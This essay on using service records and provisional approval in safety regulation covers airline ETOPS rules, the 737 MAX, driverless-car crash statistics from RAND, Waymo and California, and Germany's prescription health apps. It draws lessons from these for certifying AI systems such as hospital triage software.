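Aviation has had a one-year service requirement since 1985, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began allowing airlines to fly twin-engine airliners up to two hours from the nearest airport. An airline normally needed a year's experience with the same aircraft and engines first. Airlines call these rules ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes.

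A twin-engine airliner that loses one engine over an ocean has to reach land on the other. US rules therefore kept twins within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured in still air at the aircraft's cruising speed on one engine. The restriction grew out of a 1936 rule for piston engines about landing fields every 100 miles. By the 1980s, jet engines were far more reliable, and new twins such as the Boeing 767 had the range to cross the Atlantic.

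### The steps from 60 to 180 minutes

The FAA first relaxed the limit in 1977, to 75 minutes for flights over the Caribbean. Its *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (circular AC 120-42, 1985) raised it to 120 minutes, and a 1988 revision, AC 120-42A, allowed 180. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), which turned this guidance into regulation, summarises the 1988 conditions.

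| Furthest flying time from an airport | Airline's own experience | World fleet's experience | Engine shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | None | None | No ETOPS limit |
| 120 minutes | 12 consecutive months with that aircraft and engine | 250,000 engine hours | About 0.05 |
| 180 minutes | 12 consecutive months of 120-minute flights | Normally also a year of 120-minute flights | 0.02 |

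The world fleet's record is evidence about the design of the aircraft and engine. Careless maintenance can stop even a well-designed engine, so the airline's own year of service is used as evidence about its mechanics, dispatchers and crews. A rule for AI could likewise judge a triage system on the pooled record of every hospital that uses it, then require each new hospital to show that its own staff can run the system.

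The fleet requirement sets an amount of use as well as a length of time. A twin-engine aircraft adds two engine hours for every hour it flies, so 250,000 engine hours is 125,000 flying hours, or about 31 aircraft each flying 4,000 hours in a year. The 1985 circular also let officials shorten the airline's twelve months if it had a good record on a related engine, or lengthen them if the aircraft had made unusually few takeoffs or had not yet needed heavy maintenance.

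Even when the shutdown rate was good, an FAA board examined the cause of every significant failure, and the manufacturer had to find a remedy for each one before approval. After approval, the FAA monitored the fleet's average shutdown rate over the previous twelve months. If the rate rose above the limit, the FAA could order repairs or withdraw the approval.

In a small fleet, a single shutdown can change such an average sharply. Five twin-engine aircraft flying 4,000 hours each accumulate 40,000 engine hours in a year, so one shutdown gives a rate of 0.025 per 1,000 engine hours, which is above the limit for 180 minutes. For this reason, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal for the regulation, treats a high rate as a reason to look for the cause, not as the only test of an airline's approval.

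Twin-engine airliners made fewer than 1,000 extended-range (ETOPS) flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, the FAA reports, the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns fell to less than half its 1980s level. Engines were improving anyway, so the rule doesn't account for the whole decline. But it gave manufacturers a commercial reason to prevent shutdowns, whereas earlier safety rules had only required that an aircraft survive them.

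### Estimating a rare accident from common failures

Engine shutdowns are frequent enough that a record of 250,000 engine hours can distinguish fairly well between the shutdown rates allowed for 120-minute and 180-minute flights. At the 120-minute limit of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, a fleet would average 12.5 shutdowns in that time, and at the 180-minute limit it would average five. An engine whose true rate was 0.05 would have only a 1.5% chance of five shutdowns or fewer.

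The accident that the rule is meant to prevent, the loss of both engines, is much rarer. Its probability can be estimated from single shutdowns if the two engines fail independently. Let λ be the shutdown rate per engine hour. In any hour of flight, the chance that one of the two engines stops is about 2λ. If the aircraft then needs d hours to reach an airport, the chance that the remaining engine also stops on the way is about λd. Multiplying the two gives

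rate of double shutdowns per flying hour = 2λ²d.

With a shutdown rate (λ) of 0.05 per 1,000 hours and a diversion of two hours, the result is 1 in 100 million flying hours, which is the target in the FAA's 1985 circular for losing both engines through independent causes. With λ at 0.02 and a diversion of three hours, it is about 1 in 400 million. The stricter shutdown limit reduces the risk by more than the extra hour increases it, because the formula squares the shutdown rate.

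Directly demonstrating a rate of one double shutdown per 100 million flying hours would take 300 million flying hours without one, by the rule of three. The fleet record the FAA requires is 2,400 times shorter. It is useful only because it measures an event that happens often, and engineers know how that event could lead to an accident.

The same reasoning could work for some AI systems. Suppose software proposes a dangerous drug dose once in 10,000 orders, and pharmacists miss one in a hundred of these errors. A dangerous dose would then reach a patient about once in a million orders. A single hospital could not measure that rate in a year, but it could count the errors pharmacists catch and plant harmless test errors to learn what share they miss.

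In its 2003 proposal, the FAA extended the calculation to whole routes. Its risk index multiplies the length of the route by the average distance to an airport and by the square of the engine shutdown rate. Halving the rate from 0.02 to 0.01 therefore allows four times the route length, four times the average distance, or some combination, at the same risk. At 0.01, a typical airliner would have two shutdowns in its life, and the FAA thought it unreasonable to expect both on one flight. It concluded that independent engine failures no longer needed to limit how far a twin-engine plane could fly.

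### When both engines fail together

That conclusion depends heavily on the word "independent". The FAA says the biggest threats to long flights are failures with a common cause, failures that spread from one engine to the next, and running out of fuel. Its examples include an Eastern Airlines jet that nearly lost all three engines after mechanics fitted the same part wrongly on each, and a Boeing 747 whose engines were all severely damaged by volcanic ash over Alaska. An Air Canada 767 and an Air Transat A330 ran out of fuel and had to glide to a landing.

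Causes that stop both engines can pose a greater risk than independent failures, even if they account for only a small share of shutdowns. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, a twin-engine aircraft has a shutdown about once in 25,000 flying hours. If one shutdown in a thousand had a cause that also stopped the other engine, the aircraft would lose both about once in 25 million hours. That is about 17 times the rate calculated for independent failures on a three-hour diversion, and counting single shutdowns would not reveal it.

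One engine's failure can also make the other more likely to fail, because the pilots run the remaining engine harder and a worn engine may not withstand the strain. The 1985 circular allowed analysts to assume a higher failure rate for the second engine where the data were uncertain.

The FAA protects against shared causes of failure mainly through working rules. One mechanic should not service both engines at the same time, airlines must carry enough fuel for a bad diversion, and engine designs must withstand heavy rain and hail. In the hospital example, the software and the pharmacist may rely on the same wrong body weight in the patient's file. Multiplying their error rates would then greatly underestimate the chance that both are wrong, and the remedy would be to weigh the patient again.

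### The Boeing 777's approval without the year

Boeing asked the FAA to approve its new 777 for 180-minute flights from its first day with an airline. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) required five things in place of a service record: a design meant to prevent engine shutdowns as well as survive them, a review of what caused shutdowns on earlier aircraft, a much longer test programme, a comparison of the test failures with those of approved aircraft, and a problem-tracking system that would continue after the aircraft entered service.

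The tests included running one engine of each type through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground and making 1,000 flights with a complete aircraft. The FAA chose 3,000 because 99% of the problems that had caused shutdowns on earlier ETOPS aircraft appeared within that many flights. According to Norris, United Airlines flew 90 of the 1,000 flights to simulate airline service. FlightGlobal reported that the programme also included eight 180-minute diversions on a single engine.

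Several commenters objected to the plan. One wanted to allow 120 minutes at first, and 180 only after 20,000 engine hours for an engine derived from an existing design or 50,000 for a new one. Another argued that no test programme could demonstrate such low failure rates with enough statistical confidence. The FAA accepted the statistical point and dropped any numerical shutdown limit from the conditions. It argued that most unreliability came from basic faults in design or manufacture, which thorough testing could find, rather than from random failures.

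The FAA granted the approval on 30 May 1995, a week before the aircraft's first commercial flight. FlightGlobal reported at the time that European authorities were set to allow only 120 minutes.

In its amended conditions for later versions of the 777, published in the Federal Register (2003), the FAA reported a shutdown rate of zero for all three engine types for at least their first year in service. The rates later peaked at 0.018 for Pratt & Whitney's engines, 0.016 for Rolls-Royce's and 0.021 for General Electric's. General Electric's peak was just above the 180-minute limit and lasted a single month. The early approval therefore turned out well by the measure that the FAA used for other aircraft.

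The engines had more serious problems than those rates suggest. Engineers found significant design problems in every engine type after approval, including cracked gearbox housings and a failed bearing. Some led only to an early landing or were found during unrelated maintenance. The FAA acknowledged that the shutdown rates would have been significantly higher if every such event had stopped an engine. The first shutdown of a Pratt & Whitney engine came more than 14 months after the aircraft entered service, so a twelve-month record would not have included it. It happened because mechanics had left a plastic shipping cap in an oil line while upgrading the fleet.

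The tests had already produced evidence of many of these faults. When the manufacturers took apart the engines from the 3,000-flight test, they noted worn or damaged parts but classed them as minor deviations. Parts in similar condition later caused shutdowns and diversions in service. The FAA responded by requiring a complete teardown after the test and an analysis of what each abnormality could cause. An auditor of an AI trial could apply the same rule to small anomalies in the log, such as an odd output that a nurse corrected without harm to the patient.

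Boeing's next aircraft, the 737 Next Generation, showed that a short clean record can be misleading. Boeing asked the FAA to approve this new version of its smaller twin-engine jet for longer flights after 15,000 engine hours instead of 250,000. The aircraft had tested well and left on time more often than any earlier Boeing. It reached 15,000 hours in April 1998 without an engine shutdown. Between May and July it had six, from three different causes, and the shutdown rate rose to 0.085, above the limit of 0.05 for 120-minute flights.

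By the rule of three, 15,000 hours without a shutdown only show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.2 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, which is four times the limit. An engine exactly at the limit would have had a 47% chance of running that long without a shutdown. The FAA had not finished its assessment when the shutdowns began. It approved the aircraft only about a year after entry into service, when the engines had run for more than 300,000 hours with a rate of 0.020 shutdowns per 1,000 hours.

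According to the Federal Register notice, airlines had taken delivery of 737s so quickly, and the fleet was flying so many hours, that new shutdowns occurred faster than engineers could correct the known faults. The 777 fleet was small enough for Boeing and the FAA to keep up. Software can spread to thousands of sites far faster than airliners leave a factory, so an authority that grants early approval would need to keep installation slow enough for the developer to repair faults as they appear.

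### Concorde's 24 clean years

Concorde, the supersonic airliner flown by Air France and British Airways, entered service in January 1976 and had no fatal accident until 25 July 2000. On that day, a tyre on an Air France Concorde ran over a strip of metal on the runway in Paris and burst. A piece of the tyre struck the wing, and fuel poured from a tank and caught fire. The plane crashed, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground.

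Concorde's fleet was so small that it made fewer than 100,000 flights in 24 years. By the rule of three, even 100,000 flights without a fatal accident support only a claim of fewer than 1 fatal accident in 33,000 flights. Ordinary jets of the time had about one fatal accident per million flights, or fewer. Concorde's record was therefore consistent with it being as safe as other airliners, but also with it being 30 times more dangerous.

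Tyre failures on Concorde, like engine shutdowns, were more common than crashes and could be counted. French investigators found 57 cases of burst or deflated tyres before the 2000 crash, about one for every 1,500 flights. In six of them, debris had punctured a fuel tank. Multiplying the rate of punctured tanks by the chance that leaking fuel catches fire, as in the ETOPS method, would have given cause for alarm long before 2000. The authorities ordered changes after a serious tyre burst at Washington in 1979, but these did not remove the weakness. Engineers lined the tanks with Kevlar and fitted a tyre that shed much smaller pieces only after the crash.

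### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. About 17 months later, on 29 October 2018, one operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia. A second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. A regulator reviewing the fleet after its first twelve months would have found no fatal crashes.

The cause was a systematic failure of the kind described in the section on industrial software. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically in that situation. The plane had two sensors measuring its angle to the airflow, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and again each time the pilots corrected it.

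The fault in MCAS became dangerous only when a sensor failed, and no 737 MAX is known to have crashed because of such a failure in its first 17 months of service. Counting engine shutdowns or late departures would not have revealed the fault. But engineers knew from other aircraft how often such sensors fail, and combining that rate with an analysis of how MCAS would respond could have exposed the danger before the first passenger flight.

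The one clear warning in service came the day before the crash, about five months too late for a twelve-month review. The Lion Air aircraft had behaved the same way on its previous flight, after mechanics had fitted a faulty replacement sensor. That crew switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's report left out this step and the stall warning that had sounded through most of the flight. The mechanics did not find the fault, and the next crew took off without knowing about it. A monitoring rule for AI would have the same weakness if users could work around a failure and record only part of it.

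After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the motor and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA estimated at the time, in an internal analysis that congressional investigators later published, that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if left uncorrected. MCAS had no limit like the one for ETOPS, a number set in advance at which the FAA would demand action.

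Boeing's own employees did much of the checking before approval. US law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's staff to examine designs and approve documents on its behalf. The FAA supervises these employees, but Boeing pays them, so their ties to the manufacturer are even closer than those of outside certifiers who take fees from manufacturers. In the terms used earlier, this is first-party assessment with a regulator's authority. The system exists because the FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, and because the people who know a new design best usually work for the company that made it.

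The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Earlier that year, Boeing had changed MCAS so that it could move the tail surface up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6, and act at low speeds. The FAA engineers responsible for certification were not fully aware of the change. An international panel of aviation regulators reported that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, and it found signs that Boeing's authorised staff had worked under undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with US prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need.

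Boeing's safety analysis had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise a false MCAS command and respond correctly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to the alarms that a bad sensor sets off at once. Supervised use by ordinary crews might have tested this, but only if a sensor had failed during the trial or the testers had made one fail on purpose.

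US airlines could not fly the MAX for 20 months, until November 2020. The corrected software compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises too far, and can no longer overpower the pilots. Pilots must also train for the fault in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA must individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and must do its own check of the assumptions about pilots' reactions before delegating decisions on critical new features.

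## Driverless cars: how many miles show what

Driverless taxis now have a long public service record, which can be judged against that of human drivers doing the same job. Ten years ago, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with 55 cars and 11 crashes. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND, calculated how many miles would be enough to show whether such cars are safe, and engineers still argue about their answer.

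### The RAND calculation

Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock use this rate as their standard and assume that every mile carries the same chance of a death, independently of the others.

Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. This follows from the same reasoning as the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Even if no one died, a twelve-month trial with that fleet could show only that the cars were no more than 12.5 times as deadly as human drivers.

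Cars that drive that many miles may well kill someone, so Kalra and Paddock also calculate the distance needed to measure a death rate to within 20%. A count of x random events has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √x. For that margin to be 20% of the count, x has to be (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, 96 deaths would be expected over 8.8 billion miles.

Showing that the cars are safer than people takes even longer if the difference is small. If H is the human death rate and λ is the cars' rate, the distance is

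n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))².

The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a car that is no better than a human driver to 5%. The 0.842 gives a car that has the lower rate λ an 80% chance of passing. If the cars are 20% safer, the test requires 11 billion miles. Over that distance, we would expect about 124 deaths with human drivers and 99 with driverless cars, and a much smaller gap could easily be due to chance. If the cars are only 5% safer, the test requires 215 billion miles.

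| What the driving has to show | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
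| Rate lower than the human one, if the cars are 20% safer | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The times in brackets are for the fleet of 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic, because the human rate is uncertain and changing. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and drivers never report many of their crashes. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish safety before the cars go on sale. They recommend adding simulations and pilot studies, under rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

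The assumption of a constant rate is usually wrong because developers keep changing the software. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, still defends calculations that rely on it. The post argues that if a record would be too short to support a safety claim even if nothing changed, the claim is certainly too optimistic when things do change.

### Counting crashes instead of deaths

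Counting crashes instead of deaths would be quicker, as the right-hand columns of the table show. Bishop (2016) proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to the same mailing list. Seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. Reading from RAND's graph, Bishop estimated that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each in a year would be enough. RAND's table gives 1.6 million miles for reported crashes, which would take about 160 cars. Either fleet is small enough for a one-year trial. Aviation authorities count engine shutdowns for the same reason.

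A low crash rate is good evidence about deaths only if the abilities that prevent minor crashes also prevent fatal ones. Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, argues that the different kinds of accident are correlated, so a car that is much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too. It says it is hard to think of a plausible reason why the opposite might be true. One such reason is that minor and fatal crashes can have different causes. A car might handle slow city traffic very well and still fail to recognise a lorry parked across a fast road.

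Thomas (2016), replying to Bishop under the same title, added that the test miles must cover "the same range and frequency of conditions" as human driving. This matters because a developer can build up miles fastest on the easiest roads. According to Driverless Future, interstate highways carried about a quarter of American traffic in 2015 but had only about 12% of the fatal accidents. A car as safe as the average human driver would therefore seem about twice as safe if it drove only on interstates. The site suggests counting hours or intersections instead of miles. A hospital could similarly count difficult cases separately, so thousands of easy cases would not hide a poor record on the difficult ones.

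### Waymo's record and the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Based on its published rates, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023.

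The human crash rate comes from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's analysts include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They count vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles. If a Waymo car travels 100 miles and then hits someone else's car, Waymo has had one crash in 100 miles. Counting crashes would therefore make Waymo's rate look twice as high, even though its car went as far before crashing as each of the two human-driven cars.

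The analysts then raise the injury figure for human drivers because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, which tend to be dense and risky. They do not adjust for time of day because they lack the data. None of the cities has much snow, so the record provides no evidence about winter driving.

Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to roughly 74%. Waymo does not make this adjustment for crashes that set off an airbag, where it also finds an 82% reduction, or for crashes that cause serious injury or death, where it finds a 95% reduction.

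Outsiders can repeat most of this work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires operators to report their crashes and publishes the reports. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. An earlier version of the analysis, Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and passed peer review, but Waymo conducted the study itself.

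A more independent check came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving various companies' automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, and answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had, and Waymo's cars also had 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

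To account for unreported crashes, Waymo adds an estimate of them to the human total, while Teoh and colleagues remove trivial incidents from Waymo's total. Since both studies find about the same reduction in injury crashes, differences in reporting are unlikely to explain it. Even on the figures least favourable to Waymo, its own rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 55% lower than the institute's human rate of 1.49.

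The check was not fully independent. Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's mileage figures because no national rule requires companies to report mileage. Two of them had also co-written guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers. A separate problem is that about half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which lowers the injury rate because there were fewer people to hurt. The airbag comparison does not have this problem.

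The human standard also includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car can beat it and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that the cars were safer "on a limited scale". Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software, so under the rules for industrial software, Waymo could not use that total alone to certify the current version.

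Few other sectors have a comparable benchmark. The police record car crashes whoever is driving, but hospitals rarely count how often nurses misjudge how urgently a patient needs care. An authority that wanted to compare triage software with nurses would first have to measure the nurses' error rate.

### Injuries and deaths over 271 million miles

RAND's table shows why Waymo's evidence on injuries is strong. If driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, 161 million miles would usually be enough to show a lower injury rate. Waymo's cars have driven much further than that, and their injury rate is lower than human drivers' by far more than 20%.

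At the rate Kalra and Paddock use, human drivers would average about three deaths over the same distance. A fleet exactly as deadly would have a 5% chance of no deaths and a 20% chance of at most one. Even if Waymo's cars prevent the same share of deaths as they do of injury crashes, 82%, they would have only a 59% chance of covering that distance without a death.

Three is a rough figure based on a national average from 2013. The rate of fatal crashes that Teoh and colleagues found on ordinary streets in Waymo's cities gives about six, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, so a collision between two cars counts twice. With either figure, a difference of two or three deaths would be hard to tell from chance.

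Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to reach a conclusion about deaths, and it reports them only in combination with serious injuries. Its figures imply about three crashes that caused death or serious injury, compared with 58 expected of human drivers. At most three were fatal, though Waymo leaves out any crash for which it could not get a police report. This is encouraging, but most of the evidence is about people who survived.

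A clear answer may take far fewer miles than RAND's billions, which apply to cars only slightly safer than human drivers. If driverless cars really do prevent 82% of deaths, they would have about a four in five chance of having no more than one death in 435 million miles, which would be enough to show that they are safer.

Waymo has also tried to estimate the effect on deaths without waiting. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and used a simulator to replace one driver at a time with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but it can't reveal mistakes that only the software would make, because the reconstructed crashes all involved human drivers.

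### California's staged permits

California requires far fewer than hundreds of millions of test miles. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026. A manufacturer must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each test stage requires at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, adds that slow vehicles need only 10,000 miles per stage.

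These distances are too short to measure safety. Human drivers have about one reported crash per 526,000 miles. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 39% chance of completing both stages, 100,000 miles in all, without a reported crash. The rule also sets a minimum number of miles instead of months. RAND's imaginary fleet would finish a stage in less than a day, while ten cars driving 100 miles a day would take seven weeks, so neither fleet would necessarily drive through a winter storm. The minimum for trucks is more demanding. A million miles without a reported crash would show that their crash rate was at most about 1.6 times that of all human-driven vehicles.

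The permit therefore depends mainly on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the hardware, software and operating procedures are safe enough. According to Sidley, the DMV reviews it and may consult outside experts. A service-record rule for AI would require that outside review.

California also keeps collecting evidence after it grants a permit. Companies must report their mileage, collisions, system failures, hard braking and any car that gets stuck in the road. The DMV can limit a fleet's size or restrict where, how fast and in what weather it drives. It can also revoke a permit if the cars pose an unreasonable risk or an "imminent hazard", according to another law firm's summary, Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Manufacturers need a modified permit for certain changes. The DMV can therefore let a company start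 with little evidence and stop it later if the cars do badly.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

The DMV soon used its powers against Waymo, the company with the longest record, barring its driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had driven into a stretch of US Route 101 that was closed for construction, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite corrective measures.

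Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the construction site and its cars hit nothing. It then stopped driving on all freeways. It had offered freeway rides in five areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that Waymo had already halted freeway rides in California once that year.

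The published comparison showed little sign of these incursions, despite more than 270 million miles of driving. Waymo had left out freeways because its cars had driven relatively few miles on them. The comparison also counts crashes, so it leaves out a car that drives past the cones and stops safely. Anyone who judged the cars by their injury rate alone would have seen no change in November. The DMV reacted to the incursions themselves, before anyone was hurt.

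Three cars in one closure also illustrate a problem with counting miles across a fleet. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but every car in a driverless fleet can misread the same row of cones. The RAND calculation treats each mile as independent, so it overstates how much a fleet's record shows about shared faults.

Driverless Future argues that developers can correct such a fault in every car as soon as one car reveals it, and that an operator can ground the whole fleet instantly. Waymo did take its cars off the freeways quickly, but the incursions continued after its first attempts to correct the fault.

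### Cruise and control of the evidence

The DMV could act because it knew about the incursions. Three years earlier, it had nearly missed the most important part of a crash involving a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

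Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The DMV said Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. In 2024 it settled with NHTSA over its incomplete reports.

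Cruise had the best evidence because its own car had recorded the crash. The regulators did not know what to ask for, and the DMV found out only because another agency had learned more. Under a service-record rule, a company would have an even stronger motive to leave out information, since it could lose a certificate over one bad incident after months of waiting. The system could instead send its raw logs to an outside custodian as it produces them, before anyone knows which ones will matter.

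The public record of driverless crashes still has gaps. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had redacted part of nearly every crash description in the federal database, and had redacted some descriptions entirely. They also counted 41 Cruise crashes in driverless operation that people might have reported to the police, but they could not calculate a crash rate because they lacked comparable mileage figures. California's new mileage reports should help with this.

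Records kept by outsiders are a useful check on an operator's own crash reports. Waymo obtains police reports to classify its most serious crashes, and a study of insurance claims across 25 million miles driven by its cars found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. An injured person can file a claim whether or not the operator reports the crash. Patients' records and complaints could provide the same check in a hospital.

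### The cost of waiting

A long trial does harm if the new system is safer than what it replaces. Kalra and Paddock mention this as the less obvious error in a statistical test, where good cars are wrongly judged no better than people and so people keep driving. In the RAND report *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves modelled many possible futures to compare allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The earlier start saved more lives in nearly all the futures, and in some the difference exceeded half a million lives over several decades. Waymo, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion, makes the same argument on its website.

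Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 841 more injury crashes, including 55 that caused serious injury or death. A rule that delayed this driving would have led to some of those crashes.

However, the argument assumes that the cars are safer, which the trial is supposed to test. Suppose driverless cars took over 1% of American driving, which accounts for about 327 deaths a year. If they were 20% safer than people, a year's delay would lead to about 65 extra deaths. If they were 50% more dangerous, a year of early use would cause about 164. An authority that wanted to minimise expected deaths should then let them start early only if it was at least 71% sure that they were safer.

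Being able to stop the cars changes this calculation a great deal. If the authority could detect the danger and ground the fleet within a month, early use would cause about 14 extra deaths in the bad case, and the authority would need to be only 17% sure that the cars were safe to justify allowing it. Fleets this large would drive 2.5 billion miles in that month. If dangerous, they would have about 41 deaths where human drivers would have 27, enough to reveal the danger. A fleet of Waymo's size would have too few deaths to reveal it, so the authority would have to track injuries and near misses.

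The benefit also depends on driverless cars replacing human driving. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse it. At Waymo's current injury rate, injuries would rise only if the cars drove more than about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. But a robotaxi trip taken instead of a train adds risk without replacing any human driving.

Starting too early can cause the delay it was meant to avoid. Cruise's driverless service never recovered from the 2023 crash. Uber's self-driving programme also shut down after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Teoh and colleagues say these two crashes reduced public confidence in driverless cars generally. A company that loses passengers' trust for several years may save fewer lives than one that spends another year testing.

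Delaying driverless cars can do great harm because human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. If the people running a power grid almost never cause blackouts, replacing them with software can't prevent many, so an authority that had the same doubts about that software as about driverless cars would have good reason to wait longer.

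## Medical software: provisional approval and monitoring in hospitals

Germany has used provisional approval for medical software since 2020. Doctors can prescribe certain health apps, and insurers pay for them, while the manufacturer is still collecting evidence that they work. The process was less formal in the United States, where hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis prediction tool for years before independent researchers published a large test of its accuracy.

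### Germany's apps on prescription

In Germany, a digital health application (DiGA) is an app or web program that helps patients monitor or treat an illness. Most prescriptions so far have been for obesity and other metabolic disorders, mental illness, and muscle or joint problems. About 73 million people with statutory insurance are entitled to the apps, according to BfArM, the federal institute that regulates drugs and medical devices. The institute keeps a directory of the apps that insurers must pay for. Within three months of an application, it examines the app's data protection, technical quality, ease of use and evidence of benefit.

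In Germany, a manufacturer that cannot yet prove its app's benefit may ask for a provisional listing. It then has 12 months, or 24 at most, to supply the proof. Only apps in the lower risk classes qualify, and software in the higher class IIb must prove its benefit first. A program that sets drug doses would probably not qualify, so the German scheme is a weak precedent for provisional approval in critical sectors.

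Manufacturers normally use the provisional period for a comparative study, in which some patients use the app and others do not. This is stronger evidence than a log of ordinary use. Depression and back pain often improve without treatment, so a useless app could have a year of records in which most users felt better. The *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) from SVDGV, the manufacturers' association, notes that makers of permanently listed apps have consistently submitted randomised trials, which assign patients to the two groups by chance. An AI tool that advises on treatment would also need a comparison group, because its patients might also have improved without it.

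GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of statutory health insurers, reports what had happened to all 74 listed apps by the end of 2025.

| Route and result | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Provisional, then permanent | 34 |
| Provisional, then removed | 16 |
| Still provisional | 10 |

Of the 50 provisional apps whose trials had ended, 68% received a permanent listing and 32% lost their place. One in five of the successful apps kept only part of its original scope.

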